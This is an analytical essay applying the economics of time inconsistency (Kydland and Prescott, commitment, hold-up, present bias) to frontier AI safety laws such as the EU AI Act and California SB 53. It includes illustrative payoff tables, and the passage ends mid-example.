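# Is frontier AI safety regulation a time-inconsistency problem?

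## What time inconsistency means, and which AI rules are in question

In economics, a policy is time-inconsistent if a government judges it the best rule to announce but would rather do something else when the time comes to apply it, even though its aims and information haven't changed. People and firms make their plans according to what they expect the government to do. Because they can foresee that the government will want to change course, the announcement has little effect on those plans. Economists have used the idea to explain stubborn inflation and why firms are reluctant to invest in response to a carbon tax, and it underlies much of the case for independent central banks.

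Since 2025 the European Union and some American states have placed legal duties on frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. Governments have also delayed or rewritten some of their other AI rules, and the US administration has tried to override state ones. AI regulation may have the structure that economists found in monetary policy. If so, a strict rule may be hard to believe unless elected politicians give up some control over it. Or the changes may have more ordinary causes: a new majority disagrees with the old one, officials learn something, companies lobby, or a rival country seems to be pulling ahead.

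### The flood plain, the patent and the price level

*Rules Rather than Discretion* (Kydland and Prescott, 1977) gave time inconsistency its standard form, and its simplest example is a flood plain. The best outcome for society is that nobody builds there. But once houses go up, the government's best option is to build dams and levees, despite the expense, because otherwise the houses will flood. The government can announce that it will never pay for levees, and if people believed it, they would live elsewhere. But they can work out that the government will want to protect the houses once they are built, whatever it announced. So people build on the plain, and the Army Corps of Engineers builds the levees. Everyone has acted rationally, yet society ends up with houses in a bad place and a bill for protecting them. The remedy Kydland and Prescott mention is a law against building on the plain,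 which removes the private choice and so makes the threat not to build levees unnecessary.

The number of settlers matters too. King (2006), in *Discretionary Policy and Multiple Equilibria*, modeled the example and found that the bad outcome is possible but not inevitable. If each settler expects the others to stay away, each also expects no dam, and nobody settles. If each expects the others to come, each expects a dam, and settling is worthwhile. Either expectation is self-fulfilling. Only the good outcome remains if the government can bind itself in advance. The same is true if a lone settler's choice decides whether the government builds the dam, since that settler would also pay for it through taxes and does better by staying away. This lone-settler result offers limited reassurance about frontier AI, even though the field has few developers, each large enough to affect what a government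 does. The settler stays away because they would bear the whole cost of the dam, whereas a developer that benefits from a loosened safety rule bears only part of the added risk.

Kydland and Prescott's other short example is patents. Once an invention exists, the efficient policy is to let everyone use it, since a patent only keeps the price up. A government that always followed this reasoning would cancel each patent as soon as the invention was finished, and people would stop investing in inventions. Kydland and Prescott note that hardly anyone proposes this. Economists instead ask how long a patent should last, weighing the incentive to invent against the losses from monopoly. Patent systems have survived, so a government can face this kind of temptation for a very long time without giving in. Finding the temptation in AI policy would therefore not by itself prove that it explains anything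 a government did.

The example with the largest consequences was inflation. In the models of the 1970s, unemployment falls only when prices rise faster than people expected. A central bank that chooses its policy anew each year is therefore tempted to create a little surprise inflation. Workers and firms know this and expect the higher inflation from the start. The country then gets the inflation, but unemployment doesn't fall because the inflation is no longer a surprise.

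### What the result assumes

Kydland and Prescott call the best plan "inconsistent" because the planner will later not want to stick to it. Their "consistent" policy, in which the government does whatever is best at each date and takes past decisions as given, gives worse results. Economists usually call that policy discretion. Its opposite is commitment, an arrangement that makes a government carry out an announced rule even when it would later rather not. Buol and Vaughan (2003), in *Rules vs. Discretion*, a plain-language account for the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis, use the label the opposite way and call the flood bailout time-inconsistent. This report uses Kydland and Prescott's meaning.

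Their result assumes an agreed and fixed social objective, meaning that everybody ranks the possible outcomes for society in the same way at the start and at the end. Stokey (2003), in *"Rules vs. Discretion" After Twenty-Five Years*, shows that the problem arises even when all households are identical and the government wants only their welfare. She adds that the households' interests are alike but not fully shared, because each would like to be the exception. On the flood plain, each household would like to build by the river while nobody else does.

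The private actors' current choices must also depend on what they expect the government to do later. Kydland and Prescott say partial predictability is enough, for instance a general sense that taxes fall in recessions. The government must be free to choose again after the private actors have acted.

Stokey adds a further condition, that the private choices must affect other people. If a house on the flood plain affected only its owner, the government would have no reason to care where people built. For AI, the natural candidate for such a choice is safety preparation, meaning what a developer spends in advance on staff, tests, safeguards and security so that it can meet a coming rule. Much of the benefit goes to people outside the company, so a government has reason to want more preparation than a company would choose.

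Kydland and Prescott's case for rules holds even when officials know how large the effects of their policies will be and when they will arrive. Milton Friedman's older case for fixed monetary rules rested on officials not knowing either. Kydland and Prescott's result also doesn't require bad faith, a clash of interests or short-sightedness, and the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott's Contribution to Dynamic Macroeconomics* (2004), written for their Nobel prize, adds that it doesn't depend on unforeseen shocks. The official who builds the levee has correctly weighed all of its future consequences, but has no reason to weigh the effect that the *expectation* of a levee had on people who have already built.

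These conditions exclude much of what happens in politics, most clearly a change of administration. Kydland and Prescott treat this as a change in the social objective, which their theorem holds fixed. A new majority that repeals a rule it always thought mistaken is disagreeing with its predecessor, which is different from time inconsistency. Developers may still respond to both in the same way, because a company that expects the next legislature to repeal a safety rule has the same reason to delay preparing as one that expects the present legislature to back down. We therefore can't tell from limited preparation alone whether the cause is disagreement or time inconsistency.

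Changing a policy in response to new evidence is not time inconsistency either. Kydland and Prescott deal with uncertainty in a footnote, where they let the plan depend on what people will be able to observe. A rule can state in advance that a testing requirement will lapse if several generations of models pass without trouble, and a government that then lets it lapse has kept its plan. A government that loosens a rule without such a clause may still be responding honestly to what it has learned, but outsiders will find that harder to check.

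Stokey, who helped build the theory of time inconsistency, doubts that the classic problem explains most bad policy. She writes that many of the largest blunders seem to come from incompetence or pressure from special interests. She offers this as an impression with a few examples, including two other economists' argument that American labour law prolonged the Great Depression by holding wages too high. Her view is still a caution against making time inconsistency the default explanation.

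### Present bias, a different cause of the same reversal

Governments can abandon their own plans regardless of what anyone else expects, because people tend to give the present far more weight than the near future while hardly distinguishing between two distant dates. Economists call this hyperbolic discounting or, more loosely, present bias. Suppose a planner counts everything after the current year at half its value and does not discount otherwise. A safety measure will cost 6 next year and bring a benefit of 10 the year after. Today the planner counts the cost as 3 and the benefit as 5, and decides to go ahead. A year later the cost counts in full, as 6, while the benefit still counts as 5, so the planner puts the measure off.

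The planner reversed course only because of a preference for the present, and would have done so even with no one else around, since no firm had invested in the meantime and nobody had formed an expectation. In Kydland and Prescott's flood plain example, a planner without that preference reverses course because other people have moved there.

*Investment Policy for Time-Inconsistent Discounters* (Harstad, 2015) gives four reasons to think that governments share the bias. Officials are people and so are prone to it themselves, and they answer to voters who discount in this way. Parents who care directly about their grandchildren as well as their children will together discount distant years at lower rates. And a group whose members discount at different constant rates will reverse its collective decisions even if no single member would. Harstad's climate example is a government that wants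 low emissions in ten or twenty years but, when those years arrive, would rather wait a little longer.

Harstad (2020) argues in *Technology and Time Inconsistency* that officials who fear losing power also have time-inconsistent preferences. In *Present Bias in Politics and Self-Committing Treaties*, Harstad and Kessler (2024) describe policymakers who want future policy to be sustainable but are tempted to raise consumption while in office. In their model, this present bias leads more countries to sign treaties, especially where politics is unstable and polarised.

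The two causes call for different remedies. If the trouble is present bias, a government can bind its successors by making restraint cheaper for them. Harstad's instrument is a subsidy for green technology, which leads later officials to cut emissions by making cuts easier. He shows that this reason for a subsidy disappears when the planner discounts at a constant rate. For AI, the equivalent would be public money to make tests cheaper and security better. That would help counter a habit of postponing, whatever developers believed. The flood-plain problem comes entirely from what developers believe, so its remedy has to change their expectations.

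Both literatures use the word "time-inconsistent", which invites confusion. A legislature that votes for a strict AI rule three years ahead and then delays it as the date approaches could fit either account. If it would have delayed the rule even with every developer fully prepared, present bias is the better explanation. If it gave way because developers had not prepared, or had spent so much on their plans that enforcement had become painful, the case resembles the flood plain example.

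### Frontier safety rules in December 2026

In this report, a frontier safety rule is a legal duty on frontier developers meant to reduce severe risks, such as a duty to report, to test or secure a model, or to limit its release. Few such rules exist, and most are recent.

The broadest of these rules are in the EU's AI Act. According to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026), providers of general-purpose models have had to keep technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training content since 2 August 2025. The European Commission has had the power to fine them since 2 August 2026. The Act places heavier duties on providers of models with "systemic risk", which by default include models trained with more than 10^25 computing operations. These providers must evaluate the model, including by adversarial testing (deliberate attempts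 to make it misbehave), assess and reduce the systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against cyberattack. The EU's 2026 postponement applies to high-risk uses of AI, such as recruitment, and does not affect these duties.

In the United States, the binding rules come from the states. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations. The largest of them must publish a framework explaining how they assess and manage catastrophic risks, and all covered developers must report critical safety incidents to the state. The law also protects employee whistleblowers. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, similarly requires published safety frameworks and incident reports, with a 72-hour reporting deadline. Illinois's SB 315 is a third state measure for frontier developers. California, New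 York and the EU do not require developers to obtain a licence before releasing a model.

Congress has not passed a comprehensive AI law, Keith (2026) reported on 2 December in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*. The closest thing to a federal frontier rule is the FRONTIER Act, a House bill that Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced in July. It would cover developers training models above 10^26 operations. Under its contested clause, states could impose no "new substantive obligations" on developers in risk transparency, third-party audits or incident reporting (Broadband Breakfast, *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook*, 2026). In November Trahan published a revised outline under which stricter state laws would survive. Democrats had by then won both chambers, and Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026),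 in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, cite a report that she may go ahead without Obernolte. For now, federal attempts to displace state laws rest on an executive order, a legislative framework and a proposed agency statement. None is a statute, as Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) points out.

The White House has relied on voluntary arrangements. On 29 September President Trump and six AI companies signed an accord on "super intelligence" (Mascellino 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Under the accord, companies monitor their models for dangerous capabilities and unintended hacking, an internal team checks that the controls work, an outside auditor or evaluator checks again, and an independent board committee receives the reports (Business Standard, *US AI accord*). The accord creates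 no legal duty, no government-appointed auditor and no common testing method. In June Trump had ordered a separate framework for voluntary government reviews of advanced models. It was complete by August, but Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework* reported that officials would not say whether they would publish it.

The theory fits some of these measures better than others. The European institutions that wrote the duties can also weaken them or decline to enforce them, so a single government could in principle abandon its own plan. The main threat to the state laws comes from a different government, in Washington, whose leaders never adopted those laws as their own plan. Developers would see a federal override as a relaxation of the rules, and it could discourage them from preparing, but it would not be time inconsistency in Kydland and Prescott's sense. The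 accord contains no government rule to abandon, so if anyone is tempted to go back on it, it will be the companies.

### The argument for independent regulators

The theory's largest practical effect has been on central banks. If policymakers will always want slightly more inflation than people expect, a country can hand the decision to unelected officials whose job is to keep prices stable. Wage-setters then have less reason to expect the extra inflation. The Royal Swedish Academy traces the central-bank reforms that many countries undertook from the early 1990s to research that Kydland and Prescott began, and says the reforms arguably help explain the low inflation that followed.

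Others have applied the argument to regulation. A high carbon tax should induce firms to invest in low-carbon technology, but once they have invested, the government can cut the tax to lower energy prices, redistribute income or win votes. Firms foresee the cut and invest less. *Time-inconsistent environmental policy and optimal delegation* (Hepburn, Helm and Mash, 2004) describes this problem and proposes a remedy adapted from monetary policy. Buol and Vaughan explain that bankers will let their capital run down if they expect supervisors to spare weak banks. A 1991 American law therefore limits supervisors' discretion by requiring specific responses once a bank's capital falls below set thresholds. Buol and Vaughan acknowledge that supervisors could keep their discretion if they were well funded, insulated from politics and known to carry out their threats.

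In the time-inconsistency account of AI regulation, legislators announce strict safety duties, but developers expect legislators to give way once the duties become burdensome. Developers therefore prepare too little, which makes legislators more likely to give way. A regulator that politicians cannot easily overrule would solve this problem, because developers would expect enforcement and prepare for it. This argument holds only if the rule's own supporters come to prefer dropping it. If rules change because voters elect people who disagree with them, an insulated regulator mainly protects one side's policy after the other side wins. That may be desirable, but it needs a separate justification, which the analogy with central banks does not provide. If rules change because officials are learning, a regulator with expert staff may help while a rigid mandate does harm. If companies are strong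 enough to weaken a legislature's rules, they may be strong enough to win over a regulator as well.

Stokey gives another reason for rules that are hard to change, one that doesn't depend on time inconsistency. Misguided, greedy or myopic people sometimes hold office, and a fixed rule limits the damage they can do. In her model, a simple rule is worth having when such people are likely enough to come to power, provided the rule is well designed and constrains a good government only mildly. That last condition is hard to meet for frontier AI, because the useful tests and thresholds may change from one generation of models to the next. Keith reports that Doug Fiefia, a Utah legislator, raised the same worry about a proposal to bar state AI rules for three years, calling three years "a lifetime in AI".

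## A worked model: when a government abandons its own rule

Kydland and Prescott used a two-period model to work out when a government loses nothing by deciding policy as it goes along. In the first period, people and firms make a decision, x₁, for example how much safety preparation an AI developer does. In the second, the government sets its policy, π₂, such as how strictly it enforces a safety rule. Firms also make a further decision in that period, x₂, such as which models to release. S measures how well society does as a result.

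A government with discretion sets π₂ when x₁ already lies in the past. It has found its best policy when a small further change would neither help nor hurt:

∂S/∂π₂ + (∂S/∂x₂)(∂X₂/∂π₂) = 0

The expression ∂S/∂π₂ stands for the change in S that comes from a small change in π₂ alone. The first term is therefore the direct effect of policy on society. The second is its effect by way of firms' later decisions, with X₂ describing how those decisions respond. A government that commits itself in the first period has one more effect to weigh, because firms now base x₁ on the policy it has promised:

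∂S/∂π₂ + (∂S/∂x₂)(∂X₂/∂π₂) + (∂X₁/∂π₂)[∂S/∂x₁ + (∂S/∂x₂)(∂X₂/∂x₁)] = 0

The two governments choose the same policy only if the third term is zero, which requires one of its two factors to be zero. If ∂X₁/∂π₂ is zero, later policy doesn't affect early private decisions. If the bracket is zero, those early decisions don't matter to society, either directly or through what firms do afterwards. In any other case, a government that could commit would do better than one with discretion.

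Either factor could be zero for frontier AI. A developer might build the same safeguards whatever it expected of the regulator, because its customers insist on them. Or its preparation might amount to paperwork that makes nobody safer. The condition shows whether a problem exists, but we need payoffs to work out how large it is and what form it takes.

### One large developer

Suppose a legislature announces a strict safety rule that will take effect in two years. A developer decides whether to prepare for it. When the date arrives, the legislature decides whether to enforce the rule or relax it. The payoffs below are invented for illustration. The first number in each pair is the payoff to society, including the developer, and the second is the payoff to the developer alone.

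| | Government enforces | Government relaxes |
|---|---|---|
| Developer has prepared | 70, 20 | 50, 25 |
| Developer has not prepared | 10, −40 | 40, 50 |

Society does best when the developer prepares and the government enforces the rule. If the government relaxes the rule after the developer has prepared, the developer saves a little on compliance and the public loses some protection. Society does worst when the government enforces the rule against an unprepared developer, which has to withdraw its models and lose its customers. Everybody else is better off than if the government had relaxed the rule, but their gain is smaller than the developer's loss. If the government relaxes the rule for an unprepared developer, the developer saves the whole cost of preparing and the public carries more risk.

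The government moves last, so we can predict the outcome by working backward from its choice. If the developer has prepared, the government enforces the rule, because enforcing yields 70 and relaxing yields 50. If the developer hasn't prepared, the government relaxes the rule, because relaxing yields 40 and enforcing yields 10. The developer can work this out. It will earn 20 if it prepares and the rule is enforced, and 50 if it doesn't prepare and the rule is relaxed. So it stays unprepared, and society gets 40.

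If the legislature can bind itself to enforce the rule whatever the developer does, the developer gets 20 if it prepares and −40 if it does not. It therefore prepares, and society gets 70. The binding rule never does any damage, because it would only hurt a developer that had not prepared.

Game theorists call this way of reasoning backward induction. According to the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences, Kydland and Prescott needed it because the ordinary mathematics of planning takes the constraints on a government as given, but here those constraints depend partly on what people expect future policy to be.

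*The Dilemma of Government Responsiveness* (Rodrik and Zeckhauser, 1988) gives a general version of the game in its appendix. An actor moves first, and a government free to respond picks the reply that suits it best. This freedom gives the advantage to the actor, whose move in effect determines the government's reply. The paper's main example is a multinational deciding how much to invest in a country that will later decide how heavily to tax it.

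They add that a government gains from commitment only if anticipating its response gives people bad incentives. Suppose we swapped society's two payoffs in the bottom row, so that the government preferred to enforce against an unprepared developer. The developer would expect enforcement whatever it did, and would prepare without any government commitment. The argument for binding rules therefore depends on the claim that governments go easier on firms that are not ready.

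Economists have published a version of this story about environmental regulation. Many environmental rules work only if firms first make irreversible investments that lower the cost of complying. *Markets and regulatory hold-up problems* (Gersbach and Glazer, 1998) shows that a firm may hold back from investing to force the regulator to void the rule. Gersbach and Glazer compare this to a hold-up, in which one side exploits the fact that the other's best response depends on whether investments have been made. In the more familiar kind of hold-up, the regulator exploits the firm, for example by cutting a utility's prices after it has built a power plant. *Fragile Commitments and the Regulatory Process* (Blackman and Zeckhauser, 1992) analyses that case.

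The developer's interests conflict with the public's here, since moving from the good outcome to the bad one gains it 30 and leaves everybody else 60 worse off. The result is therefore less surprising than Kydland and Prescott's, which needs no such conflict. Stokey remarks that a government's incentive to mislead is no surprise when the two sides want different things. A large developer that outwaits a legislature is using bargaining power, and the remedy may be to reduce that power as much as to bind the legislature. Like the lone settler on the flood plain, the developer would choose well if it bore enough of the harm itself. Going unprepared would have to cost it more than 30 even under a relaxed rule, for example through liability for accidents.

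### Many small developers

If no single developer is big enough to sway the government, each one acts on the decision it expects the government to make. A developer that expects enforcement prepares, because it gets 20 if it prepares and −40 if it doesn't. One that expects relaxation doesn't prepare, because it gets 50 if it doesn't and 25 if it does. If all developers expect enforcement, they all prepare, and the government then wants to enforce. If they all expect relaxation, none prepares, and the government wants to relax. Either expectation comes true if all developers share it, and society gets 70 under enforcement or 40 under relaxation.

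If society's payoff rises linearly with the share of the industry that has prepared, enforcement yields 10 when nobody has prepared and 70 when everybody has, while relaxation yields 40 and 50. The tipping point, where the two payoffs are equal, comes when 60% of the industry is ready. A developer deciding whether to prepare therefore has to guess whether most of its competitors will.

The model also shows how large a developer must be to change the outcome alone. If a developer with more than 40% of the industry stays unprepared, the government will relax the rule even if everyone else is ready. With two equal developers, the good outcome therefore breaks down, because either can stay unprepared, get the rule relaxed, and earn 50 instead of 20. With three equal developers, the good outcome holds. If one stays unprepared, two thirds of the industry is still prepared, so the government enforces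 the rule and the unprepared developer gets −40. There are few frontier developers, so the real industry could fall on either side of this threshold. Because each developer earns more in the bad outcome, a trade association that coordinated their plans would make any number of them act like a single developer.

Economists have studied the same structure in banking and monetary policy. *Collective Moral Hazard, Maturity Mismatch, and Systemic Bailouts*, by Farhi and Tirole, argues that the authorities have little choice but to intervene in a crisis when every bank funds long-term assets with short-term borrowing. One bank's risk-taking therefore makes risk-taking more attractive to other banks. *Expectation Traps and Discretion*, by Chari, Christiano and Eichenbaum (1996), gave the name "expectation traps" to bad outcomes that arise because people expect them. In *Expectation Traps and Monetary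 Policy* (2002), a public that expects high inflation takes defensive measures, which make high inflation the central bank's best choice. The paper uses this to explain why inflation stays high in some periods and low in others, and finds support for key implications in a comparison across countries. Similarly, two countries with the same AI rule and the same developers could end up with different outcomes, for reasons that don't appear in the text of the rule.

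### When preparation itself creates the temptation

So far the government has preferred to enforce the rule whenever developers were prepared. Now suppose society gets 80 instead of 50 when the government relaxes the rule for a prepared developer. This could happen if most of the safety benefit comes from the staff, tests and security the developer already has in place, and the rest of the rule, such as a waiting period before each release, mainly delays useful products.

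| | Government enforces | Government relaxes |
|---|---|---|
| Developer has prepared | 70, 20 | 80, 25 |
| Developer has not prepared | 10, −40 | 40, 50 |

The government now relaxes in both rows. A developer that prepares gets 25 and one that doesn't gets 50, so nobody prepares and society gets 40. The government would relax even if every developer prepared, so expecting enforcement would be a mistake no matter how many developers there are. Without commitment, the only outcome is that no developer prepares and the government relaxes. A rule that binds the government to enforce still gives society 70.

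The first table shows an *empty threat*. The government would carry out its plan if developers believed it, and the plan fails only because the threat against unprepared developers isn't credible. The second shows the *strict case*, in which the government wants to depart from the plan even when everyone has done what it asked.

In Kydland and Prescott's flood plain example, the government's refusal to build levees is an empty threat, since it would have no wish to build them if the plain were uninhabited. Their patent example is strict, because the temptation to cancel a patent arises when the inventor has done the work. Their inflation example is also strict. In Stokey's version of it, if households expect no inflation, the central bank gains by creating some. The temptation disappears only at one particular higher rate, and the economy settles there. Kydland and Prescott give another strict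 example from the energy debates of the 1970s. Some people wanted to tax away the oil companies' "excessive" profits, and argued correctly that the tax could not affect past decisions. But investors who had seen such a tax once would expect another and put less money into new sources of oil.

The good outcome is consistent in Kydland and Prescott's sense in the empty-threat table but not in the strict table. It seems fairer to count both cases as time inconsistency, since the flood plain is Kydland and Prescott's own first example, though a purist could count only the strict one. If we count both, we should remember that they require different things of a government.

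In the strict case, it seems the government should promise to relax the rule for developers who prepare and enforce it against those who don't. Rodrik and Zeckhauser call this committing to a schedule, and show that it can never do worse than committing to a single policy or not committing at all. With one large developer, such a commitment would work. The developer would prepare, because it would get 25 if it did and −40 if it didn't, and society would get 80 instead of 70. The government would willingly relax the rule for a developer that prepared, but its threat to enforce the rule against one that didn't would still be empty without something to back it up.

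With many small developers, the schedule works only if the government can judge each one separately. A promise to relax the rule for everyone once the industry as a whole is ready would be self-defeating. Each developer would reason that if the others prepared, the rule would be relaxed whether or not it prepared too, so its own preparation would be wasted.

### How much commitment is enough

Commitment comes in degrees. Rodrik and Zeckhauser point out that legislators can repeal a law they have passed, but that a repeal takes a deliberate act, may embarrass them, and sets a precedent. A constitutional provision is even harder to undo. Barthélemy and Mengus (2022), in *Time-Consistent Implementation in Macroeconomic Games*, measure a government's commitment as the loss it bears if it departs from what it announced.

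In the first table, a government facing an unprepared developer gains 30 by backing down. If the embarrassment or lost votes would outweigh that gain, its threat becomes credible. In the second table, the government gains only 10 by relaxing the rule for a prepared developer but still gains 30 by relaxing it for an unprepared one. A government that would lose 15 by breaking a promise would therefore keep its word to developers who prepared and break it for those who did not. Moderate commitment thus turns the strict case into an empty threat. Many small developers could then reach the good outcome if they expected it, but one large developer would still stay unprepared.

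The government needs less commitment if it can apply the rule at partial strength, with payoffs that vary in proportion. If it applies the rule to an unprepared developer at just over a third of full strength, the developer earns slightly less than 20 and would rather have prepared. Carrying out this milder threat lowers society's payoff by about 10 instead of 30, so the developer has more reason to believe it. This is the logic of Barthélemy and Mengus, who find that in many one-off games a government can get the best outcome it would willingly carry out with an arbitrarily small degree of commitment, because it can threaten something only slightly harsher than what it would have done anyway. A central bank, for instance, could promise a bailout a little smaller than the one banks expect. The result weakens when the government can choose only between a few drastic options, or when firms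 face a fixed cost of changing course. Safety preparation probably does involve large fixed costs. Still, graduated fines are a more credible threat to AI developers than an outright ban on release.

This easy remedy doesn't work in the strict case. There the government would not willingly carry out the good outcome, so it needs enough commitment to resist the temptation itself.

Reputation can replace some formal commitment. Stokey notes that if the same situation keeps recurring and nobody is too impatient, the good outcome can last, because a government that breaks its word once loses the public's trust. Suppose a new generation of models arrives every so often with no fixed end, and one breach convinces developers never to prepare again. In the strict case, the government gains 10 from a breach and loses 30 in each later round. Keeping its word is worthwhile as long as it gives each round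 at least a quarter of the weight of the one before. Establishing a reputation is harder than keeping one. A government that already faces an unprepared industry must give up 30 now, by enforcing anyway, to gain 30 in each later round. Even if a single act of enforcement convinces everyone, this is worthwhile only if the government gives each round at least half the weight of the one before.

Rodrik and Zeckhauser doubt that governments will often make such sacrifices, since officials leave office and their successors get the benefits of a tough precedent. If officials care only about the rounds in which they are in office, the last figure means that they will make the sacrifice only if they have at least an even chance of staying in office each round.

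The public must also be able to see what the government does. Stokey illustrates this with a central bank that can either fix its exchange rate, where any departure is visible immediately, or target money growth, which people can only infer from an inflation rate that also moves for other reasons. Under the second policy, people sometimes lose confidence in a bank that has kept its word. An AI regulator's decision to quietly ignore violations is similarly hard to observe. Developers and the public will notice a repeal long before they notice that the regulator has stopped imposing fines.

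Reputation does not guarantee the good outcome either. Barthélemy and Mengus find that when the game is repeated, expectations can sustain more outcomes, and ruling out the bad ones takes more commitment than in a single round.

### Telling time inconsistency from other reversals

The results in the two tables arise because developers look ahead and the government's payoffs stay the same. A real government that drops a safety rule fits the model only if five things are true.

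1. The rule was the best one available by the lights of the government that announced it.
2. With the same aims and the same information, that government later did better by dropping it.
3. Private investment, or the absence of it, caused the reversal.
4. Developers foresaw the reversal and acted on it.
5. Commitment would have given a better result.

The first condition excludes rules that a legislature passed for show and never meant to enforce, since it can't be tempted away from a plan it never had. The second requires the numbers in the table to stay the same between the announcement and the decision. It excludes a successor government that drops the rule because its payoffs differ, and a government that drops the rule because it now thinks the models are less dangerous. To apply the second condition, we need some record of what officials wanted and believed at both dates, and public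 statements are an imperfect guide to either.

The third condition is that the government would have held firm if developers had behaved differently. In an empty threat, the government gives way because developers did not prepare and enforcement has become too painful. In the strict case, preparation that has already taken place tempts the government to give way. But developers foresee this and don't prepare, so in both cases an observer sees a rule that lapses and an industry that was never ready. The difference shows in how the government treats developers that did prepare. If it holds them to the rule while excusing the rest, it is making an empty threat, but if it excuses everybody, it may be in the strict case. A government that would have given way regardless, because a rival country was catching up or because it always puts off costs as they approach, fails the third condition.

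Many rules that governments delay will probably satisfy the third condition and leave the fourth in doubt. A developer may be unprepared because it was counting on a delay, because the technical standards arrived late, or because it could not hire enough security engineers. In each case the government faces an unprepared industry and postpones the rule, but the expectation of relaxation did harm only in the first. Evidence that preparation changes with the odds of enforcement would settle the question. For instance, a developer might slow its work on one duty after hearing that legislators may drop it, but continue its work on the others.

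The last condition can fail even when the other four hold. Rodrik and Zeckhauser show that if a government doesn't know what the other side stands to gain or lose, it can learn by waiting to see how the other side acts, and that information can be worth more than the better incentives that commitment brings. Uncertainty about how dangerous the models are can also be a reason not to bind too early. In the first table, suppose there is some chance that the developer cannot prepare in time however hard it tries, and that the government can't tell this from unwillingness. A binding rule gives society 70 if the developer can prepare and 10 if it can't. A flexible rule gives 40 either way, because a developer that could prepare chooses not to. The binding rule therefore does better on average if the developer can probably prepare in time. The two rules are equal at even odds, and if the developer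 probably can't prepare in time, the legislature does better to keep its freedom to back down.

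## The view that investment turns governments against their own safety rules

On this view, a legislature can sincerely want a strict safety rule and later want to drop it because of what companies built while the rule was pending. For example, using invented numbers, suppose a data centre for the next generation of AI models costs 100 to build. Under a loose rule it would produce services worth 130, along with risks to the public that officials put at 50. Under a strict rule it could do only safer work, worth 60. Before construction starts, building it would make society worse off by 20 under the loose rule and by 40 under the strict one, so the best plan is to announce the strict rule so that nobody builds.

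If the company builds anyway, the 100 is sunk, and nobody can get it back whatever the government does next. Relaxing the rule is now worth 80 and enforcing it is worth 60. Officials who value the risk as they did before will relax the rule. The company can foresee this, and if it collects the full value of the services, it earns 30 by building.

Adding servers here plays the same role as building houses on the flood plain. The developer gets its way by adding capacity, rather than by leaving out safety preparation as in the earlier worked model. Schiphol airport did something similar in the 1990s, when the Dutch government gave it a yearly noise quota and it scheduled so many flights that it had used up the quota by October. Enforcing the limit would have meant closing the airport for the rest of the year, so the government tolerated the violation. *Time Consistency and Investment Incentives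 in Environmental Policy* (Dijkstra, 2002) uses the case to introduce a general result. When a regulator limits a firm's output only after the firm has invested, the firm builds more than is good for society, because a bigger plant earns it a looser limit.

### What AI investment puts at stake

Data centres are the clearest candidate for investment that could turn governments against their own safety rules. Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned about $725 billion of capital spending for 2026, 77% more than the year before (Tom's Hardware, *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026*, 2026). Barnett (2026) notes in *The Closing Window*, a paper on how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI, that companies make such investments on the assumption that AI capabilities will keep advancing. A rule that stopped the advance would strand some of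 the money. Jeffrey Harris described the general danger in environmental regulation, where the longer an agency delays, the more money firms sink into the prevailing technology, until the stakes become too high for the agency to act.

The temptation to relax a strict rule is weaker when the data centre can still do valuable work under it. Barnett suggests that a regime for restraining AI development should ideally let people keep using existing systems, which would make the regime cheaper. If the data centre in the example could produce 85 instead of 60 by running existing systems, officials would enforce the rule, since relaxing it is worth only 80.

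Models that companies have already trained create a different problem. Training a frontier model may take 10,000 or 100,000 specialised chips, but only a few are needed to run it. Barnett adds that a developer cannot reliably prove that it has deleted every copy. If the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) leak or the developer publishes them, restricting that developer protects the public much less than before. The government then has less to gain from enforcement, even though it fears the model as much as ever.

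Many people also expect governments to protect the growth that AI spending brings. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a paper on insuring AI risks, calls the American economy a "highly leveraged bet" on frontier AI. It cites an estimate that AI-related capital spending made up "over 1% of GDP growth" in 2025, presumably meaning over one percentage point. It also cites an estimate that the top AI-related companies account for about three quarters of the returns on the S&P 500 share index since ChatGPT appeared. The OECD, the International Monetary Fund and the Federal Reserve have flagged the AI boom as a possible risk to global growth.

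I would put less weight on growth than on the data centres themselves.

Construction adds to growth only while it continues, so officials who fear a slowdown are worrying about money that companies have not yet spent. They could have had the same worry when they announced the rule. Fear of slower growth fits the theory only where exposure to AI increases after the announcement, for instance because more household savings become tied to AI shares. The effect of jobs could go either way, since Barnett expects the benefits of AI to win it public support but thinks that job losses might counteract this.

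Governments could also become reluctant to enforce safety rules against an AI company that public services depend on. If a hospital cannot switch to another supplier, stopping its current one hurts patients. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) records a concern that critical sectors may come to depend on a few AI companies, and says governments tend to protect such companies from failure, for example with bailouts. *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech* (2026), which deals with human rights in the EU, treats the ability of public bodies to change suppliers and keep essential services running during a disruption as a matter of rights.

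This dependence may matter more for Europe than for the United States. According to *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026), the United States and China control about 90% of the computing power behind frontier AI, and all fifty top-ranked models come from those two countries. Most other states use frontier models through foreign companies' online services, which those companies can refuse to provide. The EU therefore has fewer data centres than the United States that could become stranded assets, but more reason to fear losing access to frontier models.

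Finally, there are few frontier developers. Dijkstra and van Soest (2003), in *Environmental Uncertainty and Irreversible Investments in Abatement Technology*, model an industry in which no firm is big enough to influence policy. There, a regulator who knows that a cleaner technology is available can set the best policy and will still want it later. Dijkstra and van Soest note that this result no longer holds when firms can influence the government's choice. Lobbying is a separate explanation for weak rules, but a frontier developer's investments are large enough to influence policy without it.

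### Winning a looser rule by not investing

In Gersbach and Glazer's hold-up, firms get a rule voided by skipping the investment that would have made it cheap to meet. Breitscheidel and Gersbach's *Self-Financing Environmental Mechanisms* (2005) sets out a version with two competing firms and a pollution tax. The regulator sets the tax after the firms have decided whether to buy clean technology, and picks the rate that is best for society at that point. Suppose, using invented figures, that the most any buyer would pay is 1,000, each unit of dirty output does 180 of harm, and clean technology costs a firm 50 and removes all its pollution. The model then gives the following results.

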